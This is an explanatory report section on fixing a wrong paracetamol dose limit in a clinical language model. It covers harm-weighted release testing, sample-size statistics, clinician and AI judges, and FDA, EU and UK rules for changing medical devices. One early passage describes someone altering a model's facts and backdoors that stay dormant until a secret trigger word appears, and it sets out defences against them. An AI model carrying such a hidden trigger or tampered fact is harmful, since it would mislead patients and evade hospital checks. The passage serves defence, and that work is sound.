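A database check would miss facts that aren't in the database, and a drug with no listed contraindication isn't necessarily safe. The check could also miss a dangerous omission, because an answer that leaves out a warning contains no false statement to look up. The program has to search the whole drug label and recognise brand names and limits that apply only to certain patients.

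### Testing the facts that could do the most harm

General tests are unlikely to reveal one altered fact. If someone changed one of 20,000 medical facts in a model and a hospital tested 500 at random, the test would have a 2.5% chance of including the altered fact. Even if it did, one extra error would lower the score by only 0.2 percentage points. The hospital should instead test the facts where an error would cause the most harm, such as maximum doses, serious interactions and drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, and examine each failure individually.

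The hospital should test the model on each fact, using several wordings of the question and at least one patient case, and put the same questions to a trusted copy of the model. If the trusted copy answers correctly and the model in use doesn't, someone may have tampered with the model in use, or a well-meant correction may have damaged it. If both are wrong, an ordinary error is more likely.

Such a test can't cover every fact, and it could miss the backdoors that Das and colleagues describe, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a secret word. Keeping some of the questions private would make it harder for an attacker to check in advance that an altered model passes. The hospital should repeat the test after every update and check the model file's hash each time it loads the file.

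## How reliable a correction must be before release

No editing method has corrected every error in realistic tests, so a hospital has to decide in advance which failures it can accept and how often. It also needs enough test questions to show that a correction stays within those limits.

### Why an average score is the wrong standard

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it can rise even as dangerous errors become more common. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if they could plausibly lead to meaningful harm. With standard retrieval, the models answered 76.0% of questions correctly and chose a high-risk option in 9.6% of cases. With agentic retrieval, accuracy rose to 78.1% and high-risk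 choices rose to 10.3%.

A better measure adds up the expected harm from each kind of failure:

H = Σ n × p × (1 − c) × s,

where n is how often users ask the question, p is the failure rate, c is the chance that someone catches the error before acting on it, and s is a weight for severity.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides one possible set of weights. Its benchmark, NOHARM, consists of cases in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice, and it weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, so the weights are a convention and don't measure how much worse one injury is than another.

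The table applies them to a paracetamol correction, using invented figures for 10,000 questions a month:

| Failure | Questions | Failure rate | Caught | Weight | Failures | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a healthy adult that the limit is 3,000 mg | 9,000 | 2% | 50% | 1 | 180 | 90 |
| Gives 4,000 mg to an adult under 50 kg, with no warning | 900 | 5% | 20% | 8 | 45 | 288 |
| Approves 6,000 mg for someone who also takes a cold remedy | 100 | 10% | 10% | 24 | 10 | 216 |

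This correction would score 97.7% on average. Halving the most common failure would raise the score to 98.6% but reduce the harm by only 8%. Eliminating the cold-remedy failure would raise the score by just 0.1 percentage points but reduce the harm by 36%.

The harm from real failures can be just as uneven. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) estimated the harm if staff followed a system's faulty recommendations without review. It rated 48.3% of the failures "no harm", 43.5% mild and 7.5% moderate. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, was potentially severe. With NOHARM's weights, the moderate and severe failures make up 8% of all failures but 64% of the harm.

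The chance that someone catches an error is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the two differed, they switched to the AI's answer 79.2% of the time. The published counts imply that they accepted 16 wrong suggestions and correctly overruled 33, so their final diagnosis was right in at most two thirds of the cases where they had disagreed with a wrong suggestion. A patient who asks for a dose limit usually has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so they are probably much less likely to catch an error.

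### How many tests are enough

The calculation that gave 59 tries when probing for a 5% error also sets the size of a release test. Showing with 95% confidence that a correction's failure rate is below p takes n independent tests without a failure, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Claim | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

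If n tests produce no failures, we can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 tests if the plan allows no failures, or 473 if it allows one.

Small tests therefore prove little. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* found no major errors in 45 answers from ChatGPT-5.5 Instant about human papillomavirus, but its 95% confidence interval still allowed a true rate of up to 7.9%. (That interval is two-sided. The one-sided formula above gives 6.4%.)

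A zero-failure test is also hard to pass. A correction that fails once in 1,000 questions has a 26% chance of failing a 299-question test, so a team may be tempted to adjust the edit and try again. A correction with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should set the pass criteria in advance and use new questions after each failed attempt. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark for safe diagnosis, did this when checking its scoring rules. After the rules failed three criteria on 250 cases, it set aside the group of cases that had caused most of the problems and drew 250 new ones.

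The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures harm from both bad advice and missing advice, required the upper end for bad advice to be at most 0.5 on its harm scale. DeepSeek's average was 0.48, but its interval extended to 0.58, so it failed.

### Why rewordings are not independent tests

Three hundred answers may contain far less information than the formula assumes. If a correction fails for the name "APAP", it will probably fail for most questions that use that name, and 299 questions about "paracetamol" wouldn't reveal the problem.

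NOHARM provides a measure of this overlap. Its 100 cases each have ten variants, with changes to details that shouldn't affect the advice. The intraclass correlation, ρ, was between 0.5 and 0.85. It would be 0 if results for variants of one case were no more alike than results for different cases, and 1 if they were identical. With m cases and k versions of each, the equivalent number of independent tests is roughly

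mk ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Asking about 30 facts in ten wordings each produces 300 answers. If the correlation ρ between answers about the same fact is 0.5, these count as about 55 independent tests, and if it is 0.85, about 35. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 5 to 8%, rather than those above 1%. Adding more wordings hardly helps, because each fact can count as at most 1/ρ independent tests, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 when it is 0.85. Rewordings of a dose question may be more or less alike than NOHARM's variants, so a team would have to measure the correlation for its own questions.

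Questions drawn at random from those that different users have asked are the closest thing to independent tests of a single correction. The results apply only to that mix of users and not, for example, to a clinic whose patients ask in another language.

Repeating the same wording is still useful because a dangerous answer may appear in only some runs. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 emergency cases, running each case three times per model. Of the 324 combinations of case and model, 34 produced at least one dangerous answer, but only three did so in every run. A single run would have found about 15 of the 34 on average. In one case, a patient who seemed to have had a stroke actually had a torn aorta. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each reasoned correctly in two runs, but in the other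 they recommended anti-clotting drugs that could have killed him.

### When there are many edits

Small failure rates add up when a hospital makes many corrections. If each of 100 edits is independently 99% reliable, the chance that all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance that all 100 hold, each would have to be 99.95% reliable. Real failures tend to occur together, so the chance that every edit holds may be higher than 37%, but the expected number of failures is still one.

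Current methods are much less reliable than that. On MedEditBench, LoRA rationale edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an efficacy of 66.5%. At that rate, even ten independent edits would all succeed less than 2% of the time.

The number of side effects also grows with the number of facts in the model. With 99% locality, an edit would change the model's answers on about 100 of 10,000 other facts. Some of these changes may be harmless or even improvements, but someone has to check them to find out which.

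### A release test

The conditions below are a reasonable starting point for an error that could cause severe harm, although no standards body has adopted them.

| Test | Paracetamol example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The original question, asked 59 times in new conversations | 4,000 mg every time |
| Rewordings | 299 questions from different users, including brand names, abbreviations and misspellings | No limit above 4,000 mg |
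| Reversals | "Is 6,000 mg a day safe?" and "Which painkiller has a limit of eight 500 mg tablets a day?" | No approval of an unsafe dose |
| Vignettes (short patient cases) | Adults just under and over the limit, under 50 kg, with liver disease, or taking a cold remedy | No severe error, and the right warning for each patient |
| Advice that never mentions the fact | "What can I take for flu?" | No regimen that exceeds the limit, counting every product |
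| Look-alike drugs | Ibuprofen, codeine with paracetamol, and drugs with similar names or internal keys | No new errors |
| General medical ability | At least 299 varied questions that the unedited model answers safely | No new severe errors |
| Rerun | All of these tests, after every later edit | The same conditions |

The tests have to count missing advice as well as wrong advice. In NOHARM, omissions caused more than 80% of severe errors. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harm from bad advice but 1.13 for harm from omissions. If an edit made the model refuse every question about doses, the model would never approve 6,000 mg, but it also wouldn't tell patients the dose limit or warn them about liver disease.

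Vignettes should sometimes put the important detail early in a long conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used an AI judge to rate 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About a quarter of those that looked safe on their own were rated unsafe when the judge was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

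A random sample of general medical questions can miss a model's worst errors. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions in Wind and colleagues' benchmark, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose a high-risk option without reference text. A team should add questions known to draw dangerous answers to its random sample. It also shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as a pass. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, rates of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% to 15.0% across chatbots, but the test was too small to detect a difference.

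The team should run every test on the exact system that patients will use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) warns that safety results may not apply to another language or to a compressed version of the same model. The team should rerun the tests after any change to the language or compression, or any update from the provider.

Few edits to small models would pass all the tests, since none of the methods in MedKIT made treatment advice noticeably more consistent with new evidence. A correction that fails only the tests on vignettes and advice might still suit a tool that only looks up dose limits.

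### What experts have to judge

A program can check whether an answer gives 4,000 mg, but clinicians have to judge open-ended advice, missing warnings and the severity of each failure. They also need to check the answer key. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* reports that 37 of 142 old labels disagreed with the reference when reviewed.

Experts often disagree about harm. In Liu and colleagues' study, two emergency physicians' agreement on total scores was 0.72 out of 1, although both independently confirmed 41 of the 44 dangerous answers. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* reports poor agreement on harm, and its rule for resolving disputes was chosen only after the disputes were known. In NOHARM, three physicians rated each possible action, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

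Such rules change how many tests a team needs. If one judge spots 80% of severe errors, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 373 tests instead of 299. If an error counts only when three such judges, working independently, all spot it, they catch 51% of severe errors and the number of tests rises to 584. But if a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, even a perfect correction has only a 5% chance of passing 299 tests without a flag.

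Requiring clinicians to agree unanimously makes sense for ranking models, because it limits the influence of one unusual opinion. For a release decision, it would be safer to have other clinicians review anything that even one clinician flags, under a rule written before the test.

AI judges could reduce the workload. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes a jury of language models for cases where physician review can't keep up. On whether an answer included a listed action, NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians (0.804) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.784). This comparison did not cover the severity of errors, so clinicians should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they found no severe errors in a sample of 299, the rate of severe errors among unflagged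 answers would probably be below 1%.

### How often current models give harmful advice

Across 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools, Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of NOHARM cases. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates. These figures aren't rates of actual injury, because they assume that someone follows the advice as a complete plan, and because the grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

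Other definitions produce different rates of harm. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, counted any unsafe advice or unsafe omission and found rates from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Awareness of contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. In Liu and colleagues' emergency cases, 1.2% to 7.4% of answers were dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed 20.6% to 26.3% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. A limit such as "under 1% harmful" therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as harm and who decides.

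### Which standard a correction should meet

Medical AI has no agreed threshold, and developers largely set their own targets (*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, 2026). A hospital could require a corrected model to outperform the unedited one, match a clinician with reference works, or keep severe errors below an absolute limit.

#### Better than the unedited model

The case for this standard is that a known error keeps causing harm while the correction is being tested. Suppose users ask about the paracetamol limit 1,000 times a month and the unedited model answers 6,000 mg 90% of the time. An edit that cuts this to 5% would prevent 850 dangerous answers a month, so two more months of testing would allow 1,700 preventable ones. Doing nothing was also risky in NOHARM, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models.

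But the edit could cause more harm elsewhere than it prevents. If users also ask 100,000 other questions a month, 99% locality means about 1,000 changed answers. For the paracetamol edit, 85% of those would have to become equally dangerous to cancel the benefit. If users asked about the corrected fact only ten times a month, 1% would be enough to cancel it. Corrections to rarely asked questions are therefore the hardest to justify by this standard.

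The unedited model can also be a very low standard for comparison. On *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Llama 3.1 8B, a common choice for editing experiments, scored −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5. A hospital can also block answers about the dose or insert the NHS text while it tests the edit, so testing doesn't have to leave the error in place.

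#### As good as a clinician with references

This standard compares the model with the help a patient might otherwise get. Wu and colleagues tested 101 US generalist physicians on NOHARM cases, using either conventional references or AI. Those with access to AI did better, but still scored below leading models used alone. Models can therefore already meet this standard for some complex consultations. The standard is much stricter for a single dose limit, because a clinician who checks the label will almost always be right.

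Many people want AI to do better than clinicians. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and the public in Sweden how accurate AI should be at assessing chest pain. They told respondents that a nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100, though no finite test can prove that AI will never miss an emergency. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. By contrast, in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% of cardiologists would accept AI comparable to the average clinician.

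#### An absolute limit for severe harm

A fixed limit on severe errors is useful because many people may use the same edited model. At a million questions a month, a severe error rate of 0.1% means 1,000 dangerous answers a month, even if clinicians would have made more. The limit also prevents a hospital from accepting a dangerous model just because the old one was worse. However, any number is partly arbitrary, and a strict one could keep a useful correction from patients.

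A minimum score can apply to each safety test as well as to the average. *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* required an average of at least 6 out of 7 across six safety items, with no item below 5. Only 6 of 17 models passed.

These standards can apply to different parts of the same release. The corrected fact should meet an absolute limit, since it is the error the hospital knows about and can test most thoroughly. Other answers should be at least as safe as before the edit, and treatment advice should be at least as good as that of a clinician with references. For the corrected fact, a hospital can realistically test for a severe failure rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require 2,995 independent questions, which would be hard to find for one dose limit, so a hospital that needs that level of safety should also have a program check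 every dose before the patient sees it.

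## Regulatory rules for changing a clinical model after release

A correction that passes its release tests may still need a regulator's permission. If the model is part of a medical device, the manufacturer has to consider whether the change could affect patients' safety, and a new dose limit clearly could. In the US, the FDA can authorise a manufacturer's plan for some future changes in advance. It has authorised one for a product that probably uses a language model, but that plan doesn't cover edits to the model.

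### Which products count as medical devices

Under US, EU and UK law, whether a product is a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it to do. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about paracetamol. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). But a company that builds the same model into an app for advising patients on doses has probably made a medical device.

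US law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and law firms have summarised it, including in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
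3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA used to object to tools that gave only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that since January 2026 the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A tool that gives a pharmacist the paracetamol limit might benefit from this change. Decision support for patients and caregivers still generally counts as a device, according to the compliance training provider CITI Program.

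The fourth condition is easier to meet with retrieval than with editing, because an edited model's output comes with no source for the pharmacist to see unless another part of the product supplies one.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for professionals. It excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, but covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it.

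| Product | Likely status in the US | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot with no medical purpose | Not a device | Not a device |
| A tool that suggests a patient's dose to a pharmacist and shows its source | Often exempt | A device |
| An app that advises patients on their own doses | A device | A device |
| A model that interprets X-rays | A device | A device |

### When a change needs new authorisation in the US

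US device rules are designed for products that are assessed at one point in time and then stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission that compares the product with one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule for the highest-risk devices is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

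Under separate FDA guidance on software changes, a manufacturer can usually just document a change that only returns the device to its authorised specification. Fixing a dose table where a programmer typed 6,000 instead of 4,000 would probably qualify. A weight edit is harder to justify this way because it may also change other answers.

#### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review future changes when it reviews the device. If the manufacturer later makes one of those changes in the agreed way, it doesn't need a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA set out what they should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

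| Part | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, with the reason for each, how often it may happen, and whether staff or software will make it |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure for each change |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect |

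In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan include only changes that the manufacturer can specify and test, and that maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The developers shouldn't see the test data, and they should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

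A hypothetical example in the guidance shows the limits of what a plan allows. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that does this without missing too many real emergencies. But if the new version can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising that ability.

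Breaking the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found most makers of AI devices don't use PCCPs. The legal risk and the need for new submissions may help explain why.

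#### UpDoc, the closest precedent

On 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician. Patients can report their blood sugar by voice or chat. The clearance included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. But in June 2026 the company announced clearance for what it called the first such software to use patient-facing language models, and the law firm McGuireWoods linked the announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) treated this link as less certain, because the company might have obtained a second clearance. By August, Innolitics was citing the December clearance as an example of a device with a language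 model. So the FDA has probably authorised one such device with a PCCP, although its public documents don't confirm this.

The plan allows UpDoc to update the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can set, add newly approved insulins and align dosing ranges with clinical guidelines. It also covers new languages, new ways to enter data and features such as dosing for meals. Before any release, the software must pass every automated test, and data imported from another source must exactly match the same values entered by hand.

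Raising a maximum insulin dose is at least as dangerous as changing what a model says about paracetamol. The manufacturer can still test the change thoroughly because ordinary code calculates the doses, so the same inputs always give the same result, and the plan requires that to stay the case. The language model, if there is one, seems mainly to collect information and pass on instructions. The plan is therefore a precedent for changing a number in a program, but not for changing a fact in a model's weights.

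#### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has no final rules specifically for generative AI devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and does not change policy.

According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to a patient on adjusting insulin would rank high, partly because patients often can't check it. The manufacturer would test the finished product, not the language model alone, on abilities such as calculating doses and recognising uncertainty, and would test the same abilities again after a change.

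The paper also covers what should happen when the company that supplies the underlying model changes it. A device maker's product might then change without the maker having decided to change it. The maker could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give notice of updates.

### The European Union

#### Changes under the Medical Device Regulation

Manufacturers must tell their notified body about substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they also need its approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. For other devices, the procedure depends partly on the manufacturer's agreement with the notified body.

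"Significant change" mainly concerns older devices still on sale under certificates from the previous rules. Transitional rules allow these sales, but a device loses that protection if its design or intended purpose changes significantly. EU guidance treats a change to an algorithm as significant, but it usually doesn't treat a bug fix that way. A weight edit could be described as either, since it corrects an error by changing the numbers that produce every answer. A manufacturer would be wise to ask its notified body before making one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change plans to the device rules.

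#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an AI device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release aren't substantial if the provider set them out in advance and included them in the technical documentation. An edit made by staff doesn't fit this exception well, because the system isn't learning by itself. But the general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment, so a manufacturer could still describe a class of edits in advance.

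These rules don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates appear in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, and in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Commission can also limit AI Act duties that duplicate those in device law, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The requirements for devices could therefore still change before 2028.

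#### Who becomes the provider of an edited model

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider, but only has to meet these duties for the modification.

The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold by computing power. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

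C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, C is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. An edit that processes 10,000 tokens needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁴, so it would take roughly 500 million such edits to reach the threshold. Even an hour of training on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would fall short by a factor of more than 60,000.

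An editor will therefore almost never take on these duties. But a tiny edit can change a safe dose into a lethal one, so the threshold does not measure danger. The rules for the finished device still apply in full. A hospital that edits a vendor's device may take over the manufacturer's duties under device law and, from 2028, the provider's duties under the AI Act.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

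The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 predate PCCPs. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, included PCCPs in a 2022 programme of software reforms. In 2023 it agreed five principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada. The three regulators had already agreed principles for machine learning in medical devices. An international version of those earlier principles, published in 2025, made only minor changes to the wording, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

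In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a structure much like the FDA's. Plans should keep to the original intended use, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent, cover the product's whole life and track versions carefully.

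The principles are not law, and a plan authorised in one country isn't automatically valid in another. A company that sells the same device in the US, the EU and the UK may have to hold back a correction in one market after releasing it in another, and patients in the two markets would then get different answers.

### Correcting the paracetamol limit in a device

Suppose a vendor supplies hospitals with an app that answers patients' questions about medicines. The app uses an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it wrongly gives the daily paracetamol limit as 6,000 mg. Because the app is a medical device, the vendor can't simply edit the model and release the new version.

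If the FDA authorised the app without a PCCP, the vendor would probably need a new 510(k) for a weight edit. A plan helps only if the vendor wrote it before finding the error. It therefore has to describe a type of correction, as UpDoc's does for maximum insulin doses, without knowing which fact will turn out to be wrong. A possible entry would be:

| Item | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Change | We may correct the maximum daily adult dose of any of the 20 drugs listed, if the app's answer conflicts with the official label. We will not change other facts, add patient groups or extend the app's use. |
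| Limits | The model will contain no more than five corrections at a time. Staff will make every edit. |
| Method | We will start from the authorised model each time and apply all current corrections in one batch, with the same editing method and settings. A pharmacist will check the target text. |
| Test data | A separate team will write the questions and keep them from the people who make the edit. |
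| Tests | We will run the full release test on the authorised, current and edited versions. |
| Pass marks | The app must not state or approve a dose above the label limit. It must make no new severe errors about similar drugs or other medical topics. |
| Failure | We will record any failure that we can't resolve and will not release the edit. |
| Notice | We will tell hospitals which answer has changed, why, and in which version. |

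The release test can be the one described in the previous section. The impact assessment would weigh the dangerous answers the edit prevents against the damage it might do to other facts, and describe how the tests would detect that damage.

Rolling back to the previous model would also restore the 6,000 mg answer, so the vendor should prepare a safe version of the old model, with a filter that intercepts questions about paracetamol doses and shows the label text. The FDA would need to authorise this filter in advance too, ideally as a separate item in the plan. The vendor should switch to the safe version if anyone confirms an answer above the limit or a new severe error about another drug.

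For each correction, the vendor should record:

- the old answer, the new answer, and the source and its date
- the editing method, its settings and the target text
- the hashes of the model files before and after the edit
- every test result, including failed attempts
- who approved the release, when it reached each hospital and what users were told
- any complaints, harmful answers or rollbacks afterwards

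A manufacturer with a PCCP still has other duties. Under US rules on corrections and removals, a manufacturer that fixes a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report the fix to the FDA within 10 working days. In the EU, the vendor would also have to consult its notified body if the edit could affect safety, even though the edit falls far below the AI Act's computing threshold.

#### Where the rules don't fit

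The change in the draft may affect more than the paracetamol limit. A ROME edit to this model would alter nearly all of the roughly 59 million weights in one table, which the model uses for every answer. The vendor can specify the new limit exactly, but it can't list the other answers that might change.

Testing limits the damage an edit can do but does not rule it out. An edit that passes the release test could still cause severe errors in up to about 1% of other answers, or 1,000 a month in an app that receives 100,000 questions a month. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, acknowledges that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". Neither that paper nor the PCCP guidance settles how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable for an edit.

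Combinations of edits are also a problem. Choosing up to five corrections from a list of 20 drugs gives 21,699 possible edited models. The FDA's impact assessment compares each change alone with the original device and then considers the combined effect, which works well if changes rarely interfere with each other. Edits to the same layer can interfere, so the vendor would have to test the exact combination before each release. The FDA would be authorising a method of making and testing models, most of which would not yet exist.

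None of the six example devices in the guidance is a language model, so there is little indication of whether the FDA would accept such an entry. The vendor should ask the agency through its early feedback process before submitting it.

#### Updating a guideline library instead

The vendor could avoid editing the model by storing the official labels in a library and retrieving the right one for each question. A dose table is even simpler, because the program copies the number into the answer.

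| | Weight edit | New document in the library | New number in a dose table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in a plan | Exact for the fact, incomplete for side effects | Exact for the text, incomplete for its effect on answers | Exact |
| Testing | A sample of all the app's answers | The search, plus a sample of answers with retrieval switched on | Every entry in the table, plus the program that selects it |
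| Rollback | Restore the old weights and block the old error | Restore the old document, or remove it | Restore the old number, or block the answer |
| Evidence for an inspector | Test results and file hashes | Both versions of the text, plus test results | Both numbers, plus test results |

Replacing a document is still a change to the device. If the new document leads the app to recommend different doses, the change could significantly affect safety, and the vendor would need either a plan or a new submission. But the change would be easy to describe in a plan, for example as replacing any of 20 labels with its next official version. The vendor would still have to test the answers, since models often miss part of a new guideline even when it is in their input.

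UpDoc's plan most supports the dose table, because the plan allows updated dosing limits only if the dosing logic stays predictable. The table is also the easiest of the three to keep safe for a single number such as the paracetamol limit.

### Should the rules be lighter or stricter?

The main argument for lighter rules is that delay can hurt patients. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, and at the rate in the previous section's example, a wait that long would allow about 2,400 preventable dangerous answers. Blocking the question would avoid most of them, though the block may also need authorisation.

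Innolitics argues for less testing before release and more monitoring afterwards, because a study before release covers one version of a product, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the FDA is also considering accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. Dabek and colleagues see the low use of PCCPs as a missed opportunity to improve devices.

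Monitoring is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If an edit causes a severe error in one answer out of 1,000, clinicians who review 500 random answers a month have a 39% chance of seeing one in the first month. Monitoring also requires staff. The American Hospital Association supports risk-based oversight but warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI systems, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

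The strongest case for regulating weight edits more strictly comes from the editing research. In several experiments, edits damaged unrelated medical knowledge while scores on general tests hardly changed, and methods that worked on one model failed on another. A regulator that treated weight edits as minor corrections would miss this kind of harm.

It would make sense for regulators to base the requirements on how well the manufacturer can predict a change's effects. They could let manufacturers update a dose table under a simple plan, and allow changes to a document library if the manufacturer retests the answers. For a weight edit in an app that advises patients, regulators should require new tests of the exact model before every release, even if the edit was meant to change only one fact.
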